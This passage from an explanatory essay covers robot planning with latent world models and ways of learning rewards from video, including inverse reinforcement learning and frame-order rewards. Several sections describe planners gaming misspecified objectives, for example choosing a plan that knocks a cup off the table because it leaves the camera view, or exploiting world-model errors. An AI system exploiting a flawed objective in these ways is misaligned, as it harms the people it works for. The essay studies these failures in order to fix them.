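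*RoboJEPA* also uses a single photograph as the goal. To make it, the researchers ran the arm through a programmed motion and placed the object by hand. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials. Models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident.

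Camera placement also limited V-JEPA 2-AC. The robot's base is often outside the frame, so the model has to infer from the picture which direction a command such as "move left" refers to. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout. They also acknowledge that people may find it more natural to state goals in words.

### What a photograph leaves out

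The owner of the dinner-table robot can't photograph a cleared table until someone has cleared it, so they would probably use a picture from before the meal, with daylight in the window, an unlit candle and empty chairs. All of these details become part of the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) gives the usual cost for another latent model as an average over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, so every patch contributes, whether or not the owner cares about it.

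Some irrelevant details do no harm. If the robot can't change the daylight, the difference in light worsens every plan's score by about the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. But a guest in one of the chairs can change the order, because the robot's movements can affect where the guest sits. If an arm swinging close to the guest makes them lean out of the frame, the scene looks more like the photograph and the plan scores better.

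Details that people do care about may barely affect the measured distance to the goal. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) points out that an object's position and orientation may barely influence latent distance, even when a simple decoder can recover them accurately from the latent state. A planner that minimises this distance could then score a sharp knife pointing towards a child's chair almost the same as one pointing away.

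The goal also excludes anything the photograph doesn't show, such as the floor, the next room or the inside of a closed cupboard, so the robot can damage them without being penalized.

A final picture also doesn't show the route. LeCun's guardrail costs would apply to every state along the way, but this cost applies only to the last. The picture also shows little about how hard the gripper squeezed. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) includes a force limit in its definition of a successful lift. In one scene, chosen to illustrate a failure, a planner using V-JEPA 2.1 squeezed with up to 8.9 newtons, above the limit of 8, and also failed to hold the object high enough. A planner using a model trained with some touch data peaked at 5.7 newtons.

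A photograph of the goal shows complete success but doesn't rank the outcomes that fall short of it. Latent distance ranks them by how closely they resemble the photograph. A cracked plate in the right place may look closer to the goal than an intact plate at the wrong end of the table, though most owners would much prefer the intact one.

### A cup that falls out of view

Suppose the owner's photograph shows a table with a tray of plates at one side and nothing else on it. One plate is not yet on the tray, and a coffee cup that was not there when the owner took the picture stands between the plate and the tray. The planner compares two plans. The careful plan lifts the plate over the cup. The careless plan slides the plate across the table and pushes the cup off the edge, and the cup breaks on the floor, outside the camera's view.

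The numbers below are invented. They group the differences between each predicted final state and the photograph by cause:

| Source of difference | Careful plan | Careless plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plate slightly out of position | 1 | 2 |
| Cup visible on the table | 6 | 0 |
| Evening light | 4 | 4 |
| **Total cost** | **11** | **6** |

The planner chooses the careless plan because the cup falls out of view. If the cup had stayed in view, that plan would have had a cost of 12. The world model correctly predicted that the cup would disappear from the picture, but the objective is misspecified because it scores a broken cup as an improvement.

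The owner could take a new photograph with the cup in place. The careful plan would then score 5 and the careless one 12, and the planner would correctly choose the lower score. But the owner would have to notice every object that ought to stay in place and take another picture whenever one of them moved. A new photograph from the same angle also would not protect a cup outside the frame.

### What newer work improves

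Most work since V-JEPA 2-AC has made planners better at reaching the pictured state. *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang et al., 2025) compared encoders, predictors, distance measures and search methods. Among the search methods, the cross-entropy method did best overall. Gradient-based methods did well on simple simulated arm tasks but got stuck on navigation tasks that required a detour. Image encoders from the DINO family, which are good at separating objects from their background, worked better than V-JEPA's video encoders. The paper also found that a model can accurately predict the results of many actions and still plan badly.

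L2 distance, which is based on squared differences, beat the sum of absolute differences in every setup tested. Squaring makes one large mismatch count for more than several small ones. In the cup example, the careful plan's total would become 1 + 36 + 16 = 53 and the careless plan's 4 + 0 + 16 = 20, which makes breaking the cup look even better. So a distance that helps a robot reach its goal more often can be a worse match for what the owner wants.

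For real robot arms, Terver and colleagues measured how closely the planned actions matched those in 16 recordings from their laboratory. Their best model scored 48.2, against 42.9 for V-JEPA 2-AC. This test accounts for how the arm moves, but it treats one recorded route as correct and does not measure whether people would prefer another.

*GeoWorld* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) maps latent states into hyperbolic space, where the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre, so branching sequences of steps fit more naturally. It plans by minimising distance in that space. On two collections of instructional videos, its largest model beat the equivalent V-JEPA 2 planner by 0.1 to 4.4 percentage points when the goal was an image, and by about 1.5 to 2.6 points when it was a video clip. A plan succeeds in these tests only if it names exactly the three or four steps that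 the video shows, in the same order. A different order that worked equally well would count as a failure, so the score measures agreement with the person in the video, not with viewers' preferences.

Other researchers replace latent distance with an estimate of how many steps remain. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel in a simulated world of two rooms joined by a door. Latent distance rose with true distance at short range, levelled off at about 80 units and fell slightly beyond 120, so an agent could reduce its latent distance to the goal by moving away from it. In 26 of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, the agent finished further from the goal than it started.

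Singh left the world model unchanged and trained a small network on pairs of frames from the same recording to predict how many steps separated them. Choosing actions to minimize this prediction raised success on distant goals from 26% to 98%. The network had learned something about the wall, since for places equally far apart in a straight line, it predicted 24% more steps when the wall lay between them. Latent distance was 4% lower in those cases.

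The repair helped less with the original LeWorldModel weights, raising success only from 14% to 34%. A cruder measure, the straight-line distance between positions decoded from the latent states, reached 70%. The step-counting network performed poorly on this model's less accurate predictions, even after Singh added predicted states to its training data. All these results come from one simple environment.

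A step count still measures how quickly the robot can reach a state, not whether it should take that route. The wall raises the count because nothing can pass through it, but a coffee cup might not raise it, because an arm can push the cup aside. Sliding the plate into the cup may take fewer steps than lifting the plate over it.

Hu and colleagues' method comes closer to including human judgement, because someone has to decide which parts of the state matter for the task, such as an object's position and orientation. The method trains the model so that latent distances correlate with distances in those parts. If they include the cup's position, moving the cup should affect the planning cost more, although the goal photograph must still show where the cup ought to be. The published gains are in planning success, not in agreement with people.

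People specify less when the planner works from a single photograph. The person who gave V-JEPA 2-AC three pictures had some control over the route, including where the arm would grip the object. A planner that generates its own sub-goals reaches the final picture more often and with less guidance, but it chooses its route by latent distance alone.

### Plans that succeed only in prediction

A planner with a perfect goal picture can still choose movements that succeed only in the world model's prediction, just as a planner with a built-in cost can. For example, it may drop a plate because the model wrongly predicts that the plate will land intact. The harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to find such errors.

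*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this by running the plan in a simulator after every round of the search. It calls a plan adversarial if the model predicts success but the plan fails. One test used DINO-WM, a world model built on a DINO image encoder, for a task called Wall, in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30, the planner's normal setting, and to 28% after 60, while the plan's score under the model kept improving. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved earlier.

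Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had previously solved, and the other six failed on at most 8%. The predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones, because the search had lowered it for both.

On Wall, the researchers traced the errors to faulty training data. The positions stored with the images showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images themselves. The model learned to underestimate movement, and the planner settled on actions that were too large. Correcting the data helped most, but several other measures also reduced the damage:

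| Change to the standard planner on Wall | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Add a round-trip check | 76% |
| Retrain on corrected positions | 82% |

Tian and colleagues propose the round-trip check. They train a small network to infer the total movement between two successive latent states. During planning, the network infers the movement from the predicted states. If a plan calls for a large movement but the predicted states look like the result of a small one, the planner penalizes the plan. The check adds at most about 3% to planning time and requires no change to the world model.

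The check did not significantly improve planners that rarely lost solutions, and in one such case success dropped from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a planner loses solutions before trying to repair it.

Replanning also helps. On Wall, the standard planner reached 88% when it searched for only ten rounds and then planned a second time, almost the same as with the check. V-JEPA 2-AC was not among the models tested, but its robot trials similarly combined short searches, capped movements and a new plan after every action, which probably limited the problem. However, replanning works only if the robot can still recover, so it can't undo damage such as a broken plate.

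*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) trains the world model further on synthesised trajectories, including ones altered to provoke errors. Like the round-trip check, this brings predicted and actual outcomes closer together without changing which outcomes score well. In the cup example, better prediction would only make the planner more reliable at carrying out the careless plan, which knocks the cup off the table. That plan would probably pass the round-trip check too, because its movements match its predicted states and the cup does leave the picture.

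## Can preferences be inferred from what people do on video?

A goal photograph doesn't show the planner that the coffee cup matters. Footage of people clearing tables might, because people usually lift plates over cups and rarely push the cups to the floor. If a system could infer people's preferences from such footage, the owner wouldn't have to specify them with a photograph or in writing.

Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer preferences from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns as much of a given reward as possible, whereas the inverse method searches for a reward that would explain the behaviour observed. Economists do something similar when they infer what shoppers prefer from what they buy.

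### From behaviour to reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which rewards would make it so. Far too many rewards do to identify the person's real one. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no alternative would score higher. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a heuristic, since the person's real reward may give a narrower margin.

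People also make mistakes, and it may take only a few odd detours to leave no sensible reward under which the behaviour is optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave every possible path a probability:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f_\zeta$ counts the features of path $\zeta$, such as miles of motorway or left turns. $\theta$ holds the reward for each feature, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. To find $\theta$, a program compares the average feature counts of the paths people took with the averages the formula predicts. If drivers use more motorway than predicted, the program raises the reward for motorway miles. It repeats this process until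 the averages match.

The researchers tried this on 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using 22 features of roads and turns. On trips kept out of the training data, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

That score measures how well the model predicts routes, which is easier than finding out what drivers care about. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a system whose paths match the drivers' feature counts will do as well as the drivers, whatever their true weights are. A system that only has to drive the same streets can therefore do well even with a wrong $\theta$. A wrong $\theta$ matters more for a household robot, because its body and tasks will differ from those of the people on video.

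### What passive video leaves out

The taxi study also had a complete map. For each of more than 300,000 road segments, the program had data on which turns a driver could take next, which one the driver took and where the trip ended. A clip of someone clearing a table comes with no such record of the person's options, choices or goal.

A video can show a plate rising but not how hard the hand gripped it. Karcini and colleagues describe a common way to work around the missing action data, in which a model compares two successive frames and infers a hidden variable that would explain the change, such as "grasp" or "lift". Linking that variable to a particular robot's motors requires data from that robot.

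Video also doesn't show which options were available to the person. Suppose someone washes every plate by hand, with a dishwasher visible at the edge of the picture. They seem to prefer washing by hand if the dishwasher works, but the footage is no evidence of that preference if it's broken. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) reports that wrong assumptions about what a person could have chosen can sometimes have a catastrophic effect on the inferred reward.

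Video doesn't record people's beliefs either. Someone who puts a wooden-handled knife in the dishwasher may not care about the knife, or may not know that dishwashers ruin wooden handles.

Finally, what people do depends partly on their bodies. They walk round a table because they can't reach across it, and they pick up a hot dish with a cloth because it would burn their hands. A robot with a longer arm and a metal gripper might infer that people value walking round tables and using cloths for their own sake.

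### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose that a system somehow recovered all of this. Behaviour would still not determine the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that the following change to a reward never affects which behaviour is optimal:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number. Researchers call the change potential shaping. It is harmless because the potential added on arriving at a state is subtracted on leaving it. Over a whole path, the total reward changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the person started and not on what they did.

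Take a person who moves a plate from the table to the sink. Let the plain reward be 1 for putting the plate in the sink and 0 for anything else. Set $\gamma$ to 0.9, and give a potential of 5 to holding the plate and 0 to every other state:

| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the plate | 0 | 4.5 |
| Go on holding it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Put it back on the table | 0 | −5 |
| Put it in the sink | 1 | −4 |

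Someone with the plain reward wants plates in the sink, while someone with the shaped reward loves picking plates up and hates putting them down anywhere. Both act the same way, because lifting the plate and putting it in the sink is worth 0.9 under either reward, and no other course of action is worth more.

The difference matters when the discount factor changes. Suppose the system assumes 0.9 but the person's true discount factor is 0.87. The shaped reward fits the footage perfectly at 0.9, so the system may infer that reward. But at 0.87, the best plan under the shaped reward is to pick up the plate and hold it forever.

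Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under all the standard models of human choice, the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the right optimal behaviour only if the discount factor is exactly right. At the time they presumed that a nearly right factor would give nearly right behaviour. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that any error in the factor, however small, can produce a reward that has little to do with the true one. This is a serious problem in practice, because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

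The same holds for errors about how the world responds to actions. Suppose people carrying a stack of plates across a kitchen drop it once in a hundred trips. Their willingness to carry it reveals only the average reward for a trip. If arriving is worth 1 and dropping the plates 0, the average is 0.99. It is also 0.99 if, absurdly, arriving is worth 0 and dropping them 99, so people would behave the same way under either reward. A clumsier robot that drops half its stacks would average 0.5 under the first reward and 49.5 under the second. So a reward that fits human behaviour perfectly may fail when used for a robot with a different body.

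These results concern the worst case, and an engineer can rule out many absurd rewards in advance, for example by assuming that a broken plate has the same value however it broke. Under that assumption, anyone who valued a broken plate at 99 would throw plates on purpose, and people don't. But such a restriction must not rule out the true reward, and people do care how a plate broke, since most hosts forgive an accident more easily than a deliberate throw.

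More varied evidence also helps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ambiguity disappears for people who choose roughly as in Ziebart's model, if researchers see the same reward pursued under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The proof needs the reward to stay the same, but online video of thousands of kitchens usually shows a different cook in each, and their preferences may differ.

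### Preference or mistake?

Suppose a guest helps to clear up on many evenings. On video, they scrape a plate before stacking it 90% of the time and skip the scraping 10% of the time. The usual model makes the odds of a choice depend on the difference in reward, $\Delta R$, and on a number $\beta$ that measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Nine to one then gives

$$e^{\beta \Delta R} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9 \quad\text{so}\quad \beta\,\Delta R = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

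The video fixes the product but neither of the two factors:

| $\beta$ | $\Delta R$ | What the guest is like |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | Has a weak preference for scraping and chooses reliably |
| 1 | 2.2 | Has a moderate preference and makes some mistakes |
| 0.1 | 22 | Has a strong preference but chooses almost at random |
| −1 | −2.2 | Would rather not scrape, but usually does |

Watching another thousand plates would only make the 90% more precise.

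As long as $\beta$ is positive, a wrong value does limited harm. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that it leaves the ranking of all possible policies unchanged, because it only scales the rewards. The scale matters when a system has to weigh the inferred reward against something else. Suppose a guardrail adds a penalty of 3 for reaching close to a person, and the robot would have to reach past someone to scrape a plate. The robot would leave the plate alone if $\Delta R$ were 0.22, but would reach for it if $\Delta R$ were 22. Two guests who each choose something 90% of the time may care about it to very different degrees, so a robot can't tell from their figures whose wish should come first.

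Some habits fit a negative $\beta$. For example, a guest may check their phone whenever it buzzes at dinner and regret it nearly every time. The standard model handles many other departures from its assumptions, because it still identifies the best option if people choose that option more often than any other, but it fails when people usually make the mistake.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general result that covers the guest's case. It describes a person by a reward $R$ and a decision rule $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. Any pair for which $p(R) = \pi$ fits the policy $\pi$ that an observer sees. Every reward belongs to some such pair, because one possible decision rule ignores the reward and does what the person did.

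The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and found that some useless explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The guest wants nothing and scrapes plates anyway.
- The guest wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it.
- The guest hates everything they do, and always picks what they hate most.

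Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. A realistic explanation must also describe human error, which takes a lot of detail. In one experiment the paper cites, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the reward and the decision rule in any realistic explanation produces the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't even settle whether a reward is positive or negative.

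The proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation, so more footage wouldn't help. The same limit would apply to a world model that predicted people perfectly. If a robot knows only how the person behaves, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that realistic explanations are longer than the useless ones, a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The results on simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language. The basic ambiguity doesn't depend on the conjecture or on that assumption. It also doesn't make inference hopeless, since people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions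 that they didn't learn from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. Most people would assume, for instance, that a guest who scrapes plates doesn't want them dirty. A robot would need some of these assumptions too.

### Assuming particular kinds of error

One approach builds known human errors into the decision rule. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists find that they discount steeply at first and more gently later. Under one such rule, a benefit of $V$ that arrives after $t$ hours feels worth $V/(1+0.1t)$ now, and downsides are discounted in the same way.

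Suppose that, on the same scale, the effort of washing up is 6 and the value of a clean kitchen at breakfast, ten hours later, is 10. In the evening, the clean kitchen feels worth only 5, so the owner goes to bed and leaves the dishes. A day earlier, the effort felt like 1.8 and the clean kitchen felt worth 2.3, so the owner intended to wash up. This change of mind could not happen if the owner discounted the future at a constant rate.

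The video shows dirty dishes left in the sink night after night. A system that assumes a constant rate infers that the owner prefers to leave them there. A system with the psychologists' rule can infer that the owner would welcome a robot that washed up, but this inference depends entirely on the kind of error the system assumes. If the owner leaves pans to soak because they come cleaner, the robot will mistake a sensible preference for weakness of will and wash the pans too soon.

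Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers such biases and the person's preferences together. Better models of error seem to help. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the decision rule from data instead of writing it by hand, but ran into considerable practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human choice will ever be entirely right outside very narrow domains.

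### Inverse planning with beliefs

A guest opens the left-hand cupboard, closes it, opens the right-hand one and takes out a glass. The guest probably wanted a glass and thought the glasses were on the left, though a literal reading of these actions would suggest that the guest likes opening cupboards.

Inverse planning looks for explanations of this kind. The system imagines a person with a certain goal, works out how that person would plan, and checks whether the plan matches the footage. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Baker and colleagues and Ullman and colleagues with inferring people's goals in this way. When the system is uncertain about beliefs as well, it considers every combination of a goal $g$ and a belief $b$ that could have led to the actions $a$:

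$$P(g, b \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid g, b)\; P(g)\; P(b)$$

The first factor on the right expresses the assumption that people plan sensibly given what they believe. The other two are the system's guesses, before it watches any video, about what people want and know.

Those guesses can decide the result. Say a guest spoons white powder from a jar into their coffee, and the jar contains salt. Assume that 99% of guests want sugar in their coffee, that 1% want salt, and that everyone takes the jar they think is the right one. What the system concludes then depends on how often it assumes that people mix up the jars:

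| Assumed chance of a mix-up | Inferred chance that the guest wanted sugar |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 5% | 84% |

If a video shows a guest spooning salt into coffee, the guest may like salted coffee or may have mistaken the salt for sugar. A system that assumes people always know what is in the jar will keep serving salted coffee to a guest who wanted sugar. A system that assumes frequent mix-ups will give sugar to the rare guest who likes salt. The rest of the video might help, since most people who sip salted coffee by accident grimace, but to use that clue the system needs a further assumption about how facial expressions relate to preferences.

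### What an undisturbed room reveals

A system may be able to learn something about preferences without seeing anyone act. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest route runs through a vase. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now, and if she wanted it broken, she would have broken it. Since it is still standing, she presumably wants it intact.

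The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, turns this into a calculation. For a candidate reward $\theta$, it adds up the probability of every history $\tau$ that could have ended in the state $s_0$ that the robot finds:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

It then searches for the $\theta$ that maximizes this sum. Anything that takes effort to bring about or preserve counts as evidence. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that Alice wants apples, because they wouldn't have ended up in the basket on their own. Dust on a vase is very weak evidence, since it gathers regardless of what the owner wants.

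This reasoning could supply much of what the goal photograph lacked. The coffee cup is still standing on a table where people have passed plates all evening, so they have evidently avoided it. The candle is burning, so someone must have lit it.

Inferring preferences from the state of a room assumes that people could have changed the room and that it therefore looks the way they want. After dinner this is only partly true. The dirty plates are there because the guests have finished with them, but a robot that treated the whole scene as what people wanted would infer that they want dirty plates on the table. Shah and Krasheninnikov acknowledge this problem with a messy room, which gives the robot no reason to tidy. They add the inferred reward to the one the owner specifies, with an adjustable weight. The robot breaks the vase if that weight is too low and leaves the table dirty if it is too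 high. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that a robot should ideally ask when the two rewards conflict.

The method also reveals little about whether people care about objects they rarely go near. In one test, the vase stood far from Alice's usual routes. She was unlikely to break it whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned almost nothing from finding it whole. The same would be true of heirlooms on a high shelf.

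All the tests used small grid worlds in which the robot knew exactly what every action would do. Shah and Krasheninnikov regard unknown dynamics as an especially hard extension, because the robot has to simulate what Alice must have done. A world model trained on video might supply those simulations, but its mistakes would affect the inferred preferences. For example, if the model underestimated how easily vases fall, the robot would infer that Alice made no effort to keep one upright and doesn't mind whether it falls.

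### Treating video as the pursuit of many goals

All of these methods try to find the one reward behind what a person did. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, don't try to identify it. Their system learns from unlabelled video what would probably happen if someone pursued any of a large number of intentions. It estimates

$$V(s, s_+, z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s_+) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\; z\right]$$

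which measures how likely, and how soon, someone who starts in state $s$ with intention $z$ is to pass through state $s_+$. For example, $s$ might be a full table, $z$ the intention to fill the dishwasher, and $s_+$ a moment when the person is holding a plate.

Nobody tells the system what the people on video intended. Training works as follows:

1. The program takes two successive frames from the video.
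2. It picks another frame at random and treats it as a possible goal. A third random frame serves as the outcome to predict.
3. It checks whether the step between the two successive frames brought the goal closer, according to its current estimates.
4. If so, it treats the step as something a person with that goal would do, and uses it to update the estimate for the outcome. If the step led away from the goal, the update counts for much less.

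A clip of someone carrying a plate to the sink therefore also contributes to the estimates for rinsing a plate, reaching the tap and leaving the table. The calculation never uses the person's actions.

The researchers tested what the system had learned about states by giving it to a second learner, along with a small dataset that included actions and rewards. On four simulated maze tasks, the system learned from recordings of an agent's state (numbers such as its position) instead of video. This raised scores from 0.18–0.45 to 0.32–0.75. A learner that was also given the actions and rewards for all of those recordings scored 0.41–0.75. For four Atari games, the system learned from about 90 minutes of YouTube footage per game, including one video that someone had filmed by pointing a phone at the screen. The results were clearly better than those of competing methods on three of the games.

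The method also worked with unfamiliar bodies. In a block-pushing task with agents of four shapes, it was the only one tested that learned useful representations from videos showing only agents shaped differently from the learner. A rival method, which infers the actions missing from the videos after training on the learner's own recordings, performed decently when the bodies matched but otherwise failed completely.

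The main assumption is that progress towards a goal results from the person's actions, not luck. If someone tosses a plate at the drying rack and it happens to land upright, the plate is closer to being dry, so the method may treat tossing as what a person who wants dry plates would do. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards optimism when chance affects outcomes. It was not a major problem in their experiments, but luck can affect outcomes in more ways in a kitchen than in a simulated maze.

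Because the system doesn't choose between intentions, it avoids most of the ambiguity in the other methods, but it also learns nothing about which intentions are good. Any frame in the footage can serve as a goal, including one that shows a floor covered in broken glass. If kitchen videos showed people both loading the dishwasher and smashing plates, training on them could prepare a robot equally well for either. In the maze tasks, the researchers supplied the reward for reaching the top right-hand corner in the second dataset. The estimates also don't distinguish steps that people customarily take from steps that they are obliged to take.

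## What is learned when later frames are treated as better?

Ghosh and colleagues' system doesn't specify which goals are good. The most common way to get a reward from passive video resolves this by assuming that the person in the video succeeded. The last frame then shows what they wanted, and each frame is treated as a little better than the one before. The order of the frames serves as the labels, so nobody has to add them.

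### VIP: distance as time remaining

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, introduced a method called VIP that charges the person on video a cost of 1 for every frame before the goal. The value of a frame is then minus the number of frames still to go, with distant ones discounted. VIP trains an image encoder $\phi$ so that latent distance represents this number:

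$$V(o, g) = -\left\| \phi(o) - \phi(g) \right\|_2$$

Here $o$ is the current frame, $g$ is a picture of the goal, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. The robot's reward for a step is the change in value:

$$R(o_t, o_{t+1}) = V(o_{t+1}, g) - V(o_t, g)$$

If moving a plate cuts the distance from 10 to 8, the robot gains 2 points of reward. It loses 2 points if it moves the plate back, so moving the plate back and forth earns it no net reward.

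Training takes a stretch of video and treats its first frame as the start and its last as the goal. If $d_t$ is the latent distance from frame $t$ to the last frame, the released code minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\, d_0 + \log \, \underset{t}{\mathrm{mean}} \; e^{\,1 + \gamma d_{t+1} - d_t}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The first term pulls the start towards the goal. The second is large when a frame is no further from the goal than the frame after it, so it pushes earlier frames away. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, proved that this loss has no minimum, because stretching all the distances together can lower it forever. In practice they found that the distances often settle at roughly a multiple of the discounted frame count, but nothing guarantees this.

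Ma and colleagues trained VIP on Ego4D, a large collection of everyday video from head-mounted cameras, with no robot data. In a simulated kitchen, a planner using VIP's reward solved about 30% of the tasks, and about 44% when it could try more action sequences. With rewards from other image encoders, trying more sequences often made the planner worse, because it found movements that scored well without advancing the task. On a real robot arm with about 20 demonstrations per task, plain imitation succeeded 10–50% of the time across four tasks. Giving more weight to the steps that VIP rewarded raised this to 60–100%.

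VIP still needs a goal photograph, so whatever the photograph leaves out is missing from the reward too.

### Rank2Reward: putting frames in order

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, trained a network $u$ that scores single frames and, in its basic form, needs no goal photograph. For two frames $s_i$ and $s_j$ from the same video, the probability that $s_i$ ranks higher is

$$P(s_i \succ s_j) = \frac{e^{u(s_i)}}{e^{u(s_i)} + e^{u(s_j)}}$$

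Researchers call this the Bradley–Terry model and usually fit it to people's comparisons. Here timestamps replace those comparisons, and training raises the probability that the later frame ranks higher. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrations are optimal and that progress never goes backwards.

The network sees only successful video, so its scores for anything else are unreliable. In a simple maze, it gave high scores to areas that no demonstrator had visited, and a robot learning from those scores would head there. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to estimate the probability $D(s)$ that a frame comes from the demonstrations and not from the robot's own attempts. The full reward is

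$$r(s) = \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(s)}} + \alpha \log \frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the classifier. With this reward, a real arm learned to open a drawer and to sweep every object off a table. A reward based on a similar classifier alone left 60% of the objects behind and never taught the arm to open the drawer.

The classifier makes the reward harder to exploit, but it penalises everything unfamiliar, including a better way to clear a table. Yang and colleagues also found it sensitive to changes in the background.

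### TimeRewarder: how far forward or back

TimeRewarder, the method of Liu and colleagues, predicts the time between two frames, with a sign for direction. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the target is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

In a video of 101 frames, the network is trained to predict 0.1 for going from frame 20 to frame 30, and −0.1 for going from frame 30 to frame 20. Training on pairs in both orders teaches it to give negative numbers to changes that look like the task running backwards. Close pairs appear in training more often than distant ones, because the robot's reward at each step is the network's prediction for two neighbouring camera frames.

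The researchers tested this on ten simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a window or dropping a ball into a basket, with 100 demonstration videos for each. After 200,000 steps of practice, the robot succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten. TimeRewarder also outperformed the benchmark's hand-written reward on nine tasks, probably because that reward gives little guidance before the gripper touches anything. In these runs, however, the simulator also signaled to the robot whenever it had succeeded, so the complete objective included a correct definition of success that did not come from the video.

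Reversed pairs mattered most where a failed attempt resembled a successful one. Without them, performance fell sharply on the ball task and on a task of pushing a kettle with a stick, because the network scored failed grasps as partial progress. In one failed attempt at opening a window, the arm made the right motion in mid-air without touching the handle. VIP and Rank2Reward rewarded this attempt, but TimeRewarder did not.

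Human video helped too. On three tasks, 20 videos of people and a single simulated demonstration each gave poor results alone, but together they worked much better.

### What the order of frames hides

All three methods depend on the footage going steadily from worse to better. Ordinary footage of a kitchen often doesn't:

| What happens on video | Label from frame order | What the owner would probably think |
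|---|---|---|
| The host stops to answer the phone | Progress | Nothing has changed |
| The host walks the long way round the table | Progress | Wasted effort |
| The host wipes the same spot again and again | A different label for each similar frame | It depends how clean the spot is |
| A plate slips and breaks | Progress | Worse than before |
| Someone puts a dirty plate back on the table | Progress | Back to an earlier stage |

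Suppose the host clears half the table in 20 seconds, talks on the phone for 60 and clears the rest in another 20. Measured by elapsed time, the task is 20% complete when the call starts and 80% complete when it ends, although the table looks the same. The network can predict a value in between or use some other difference between the frames, such as the phone in the host's hand.

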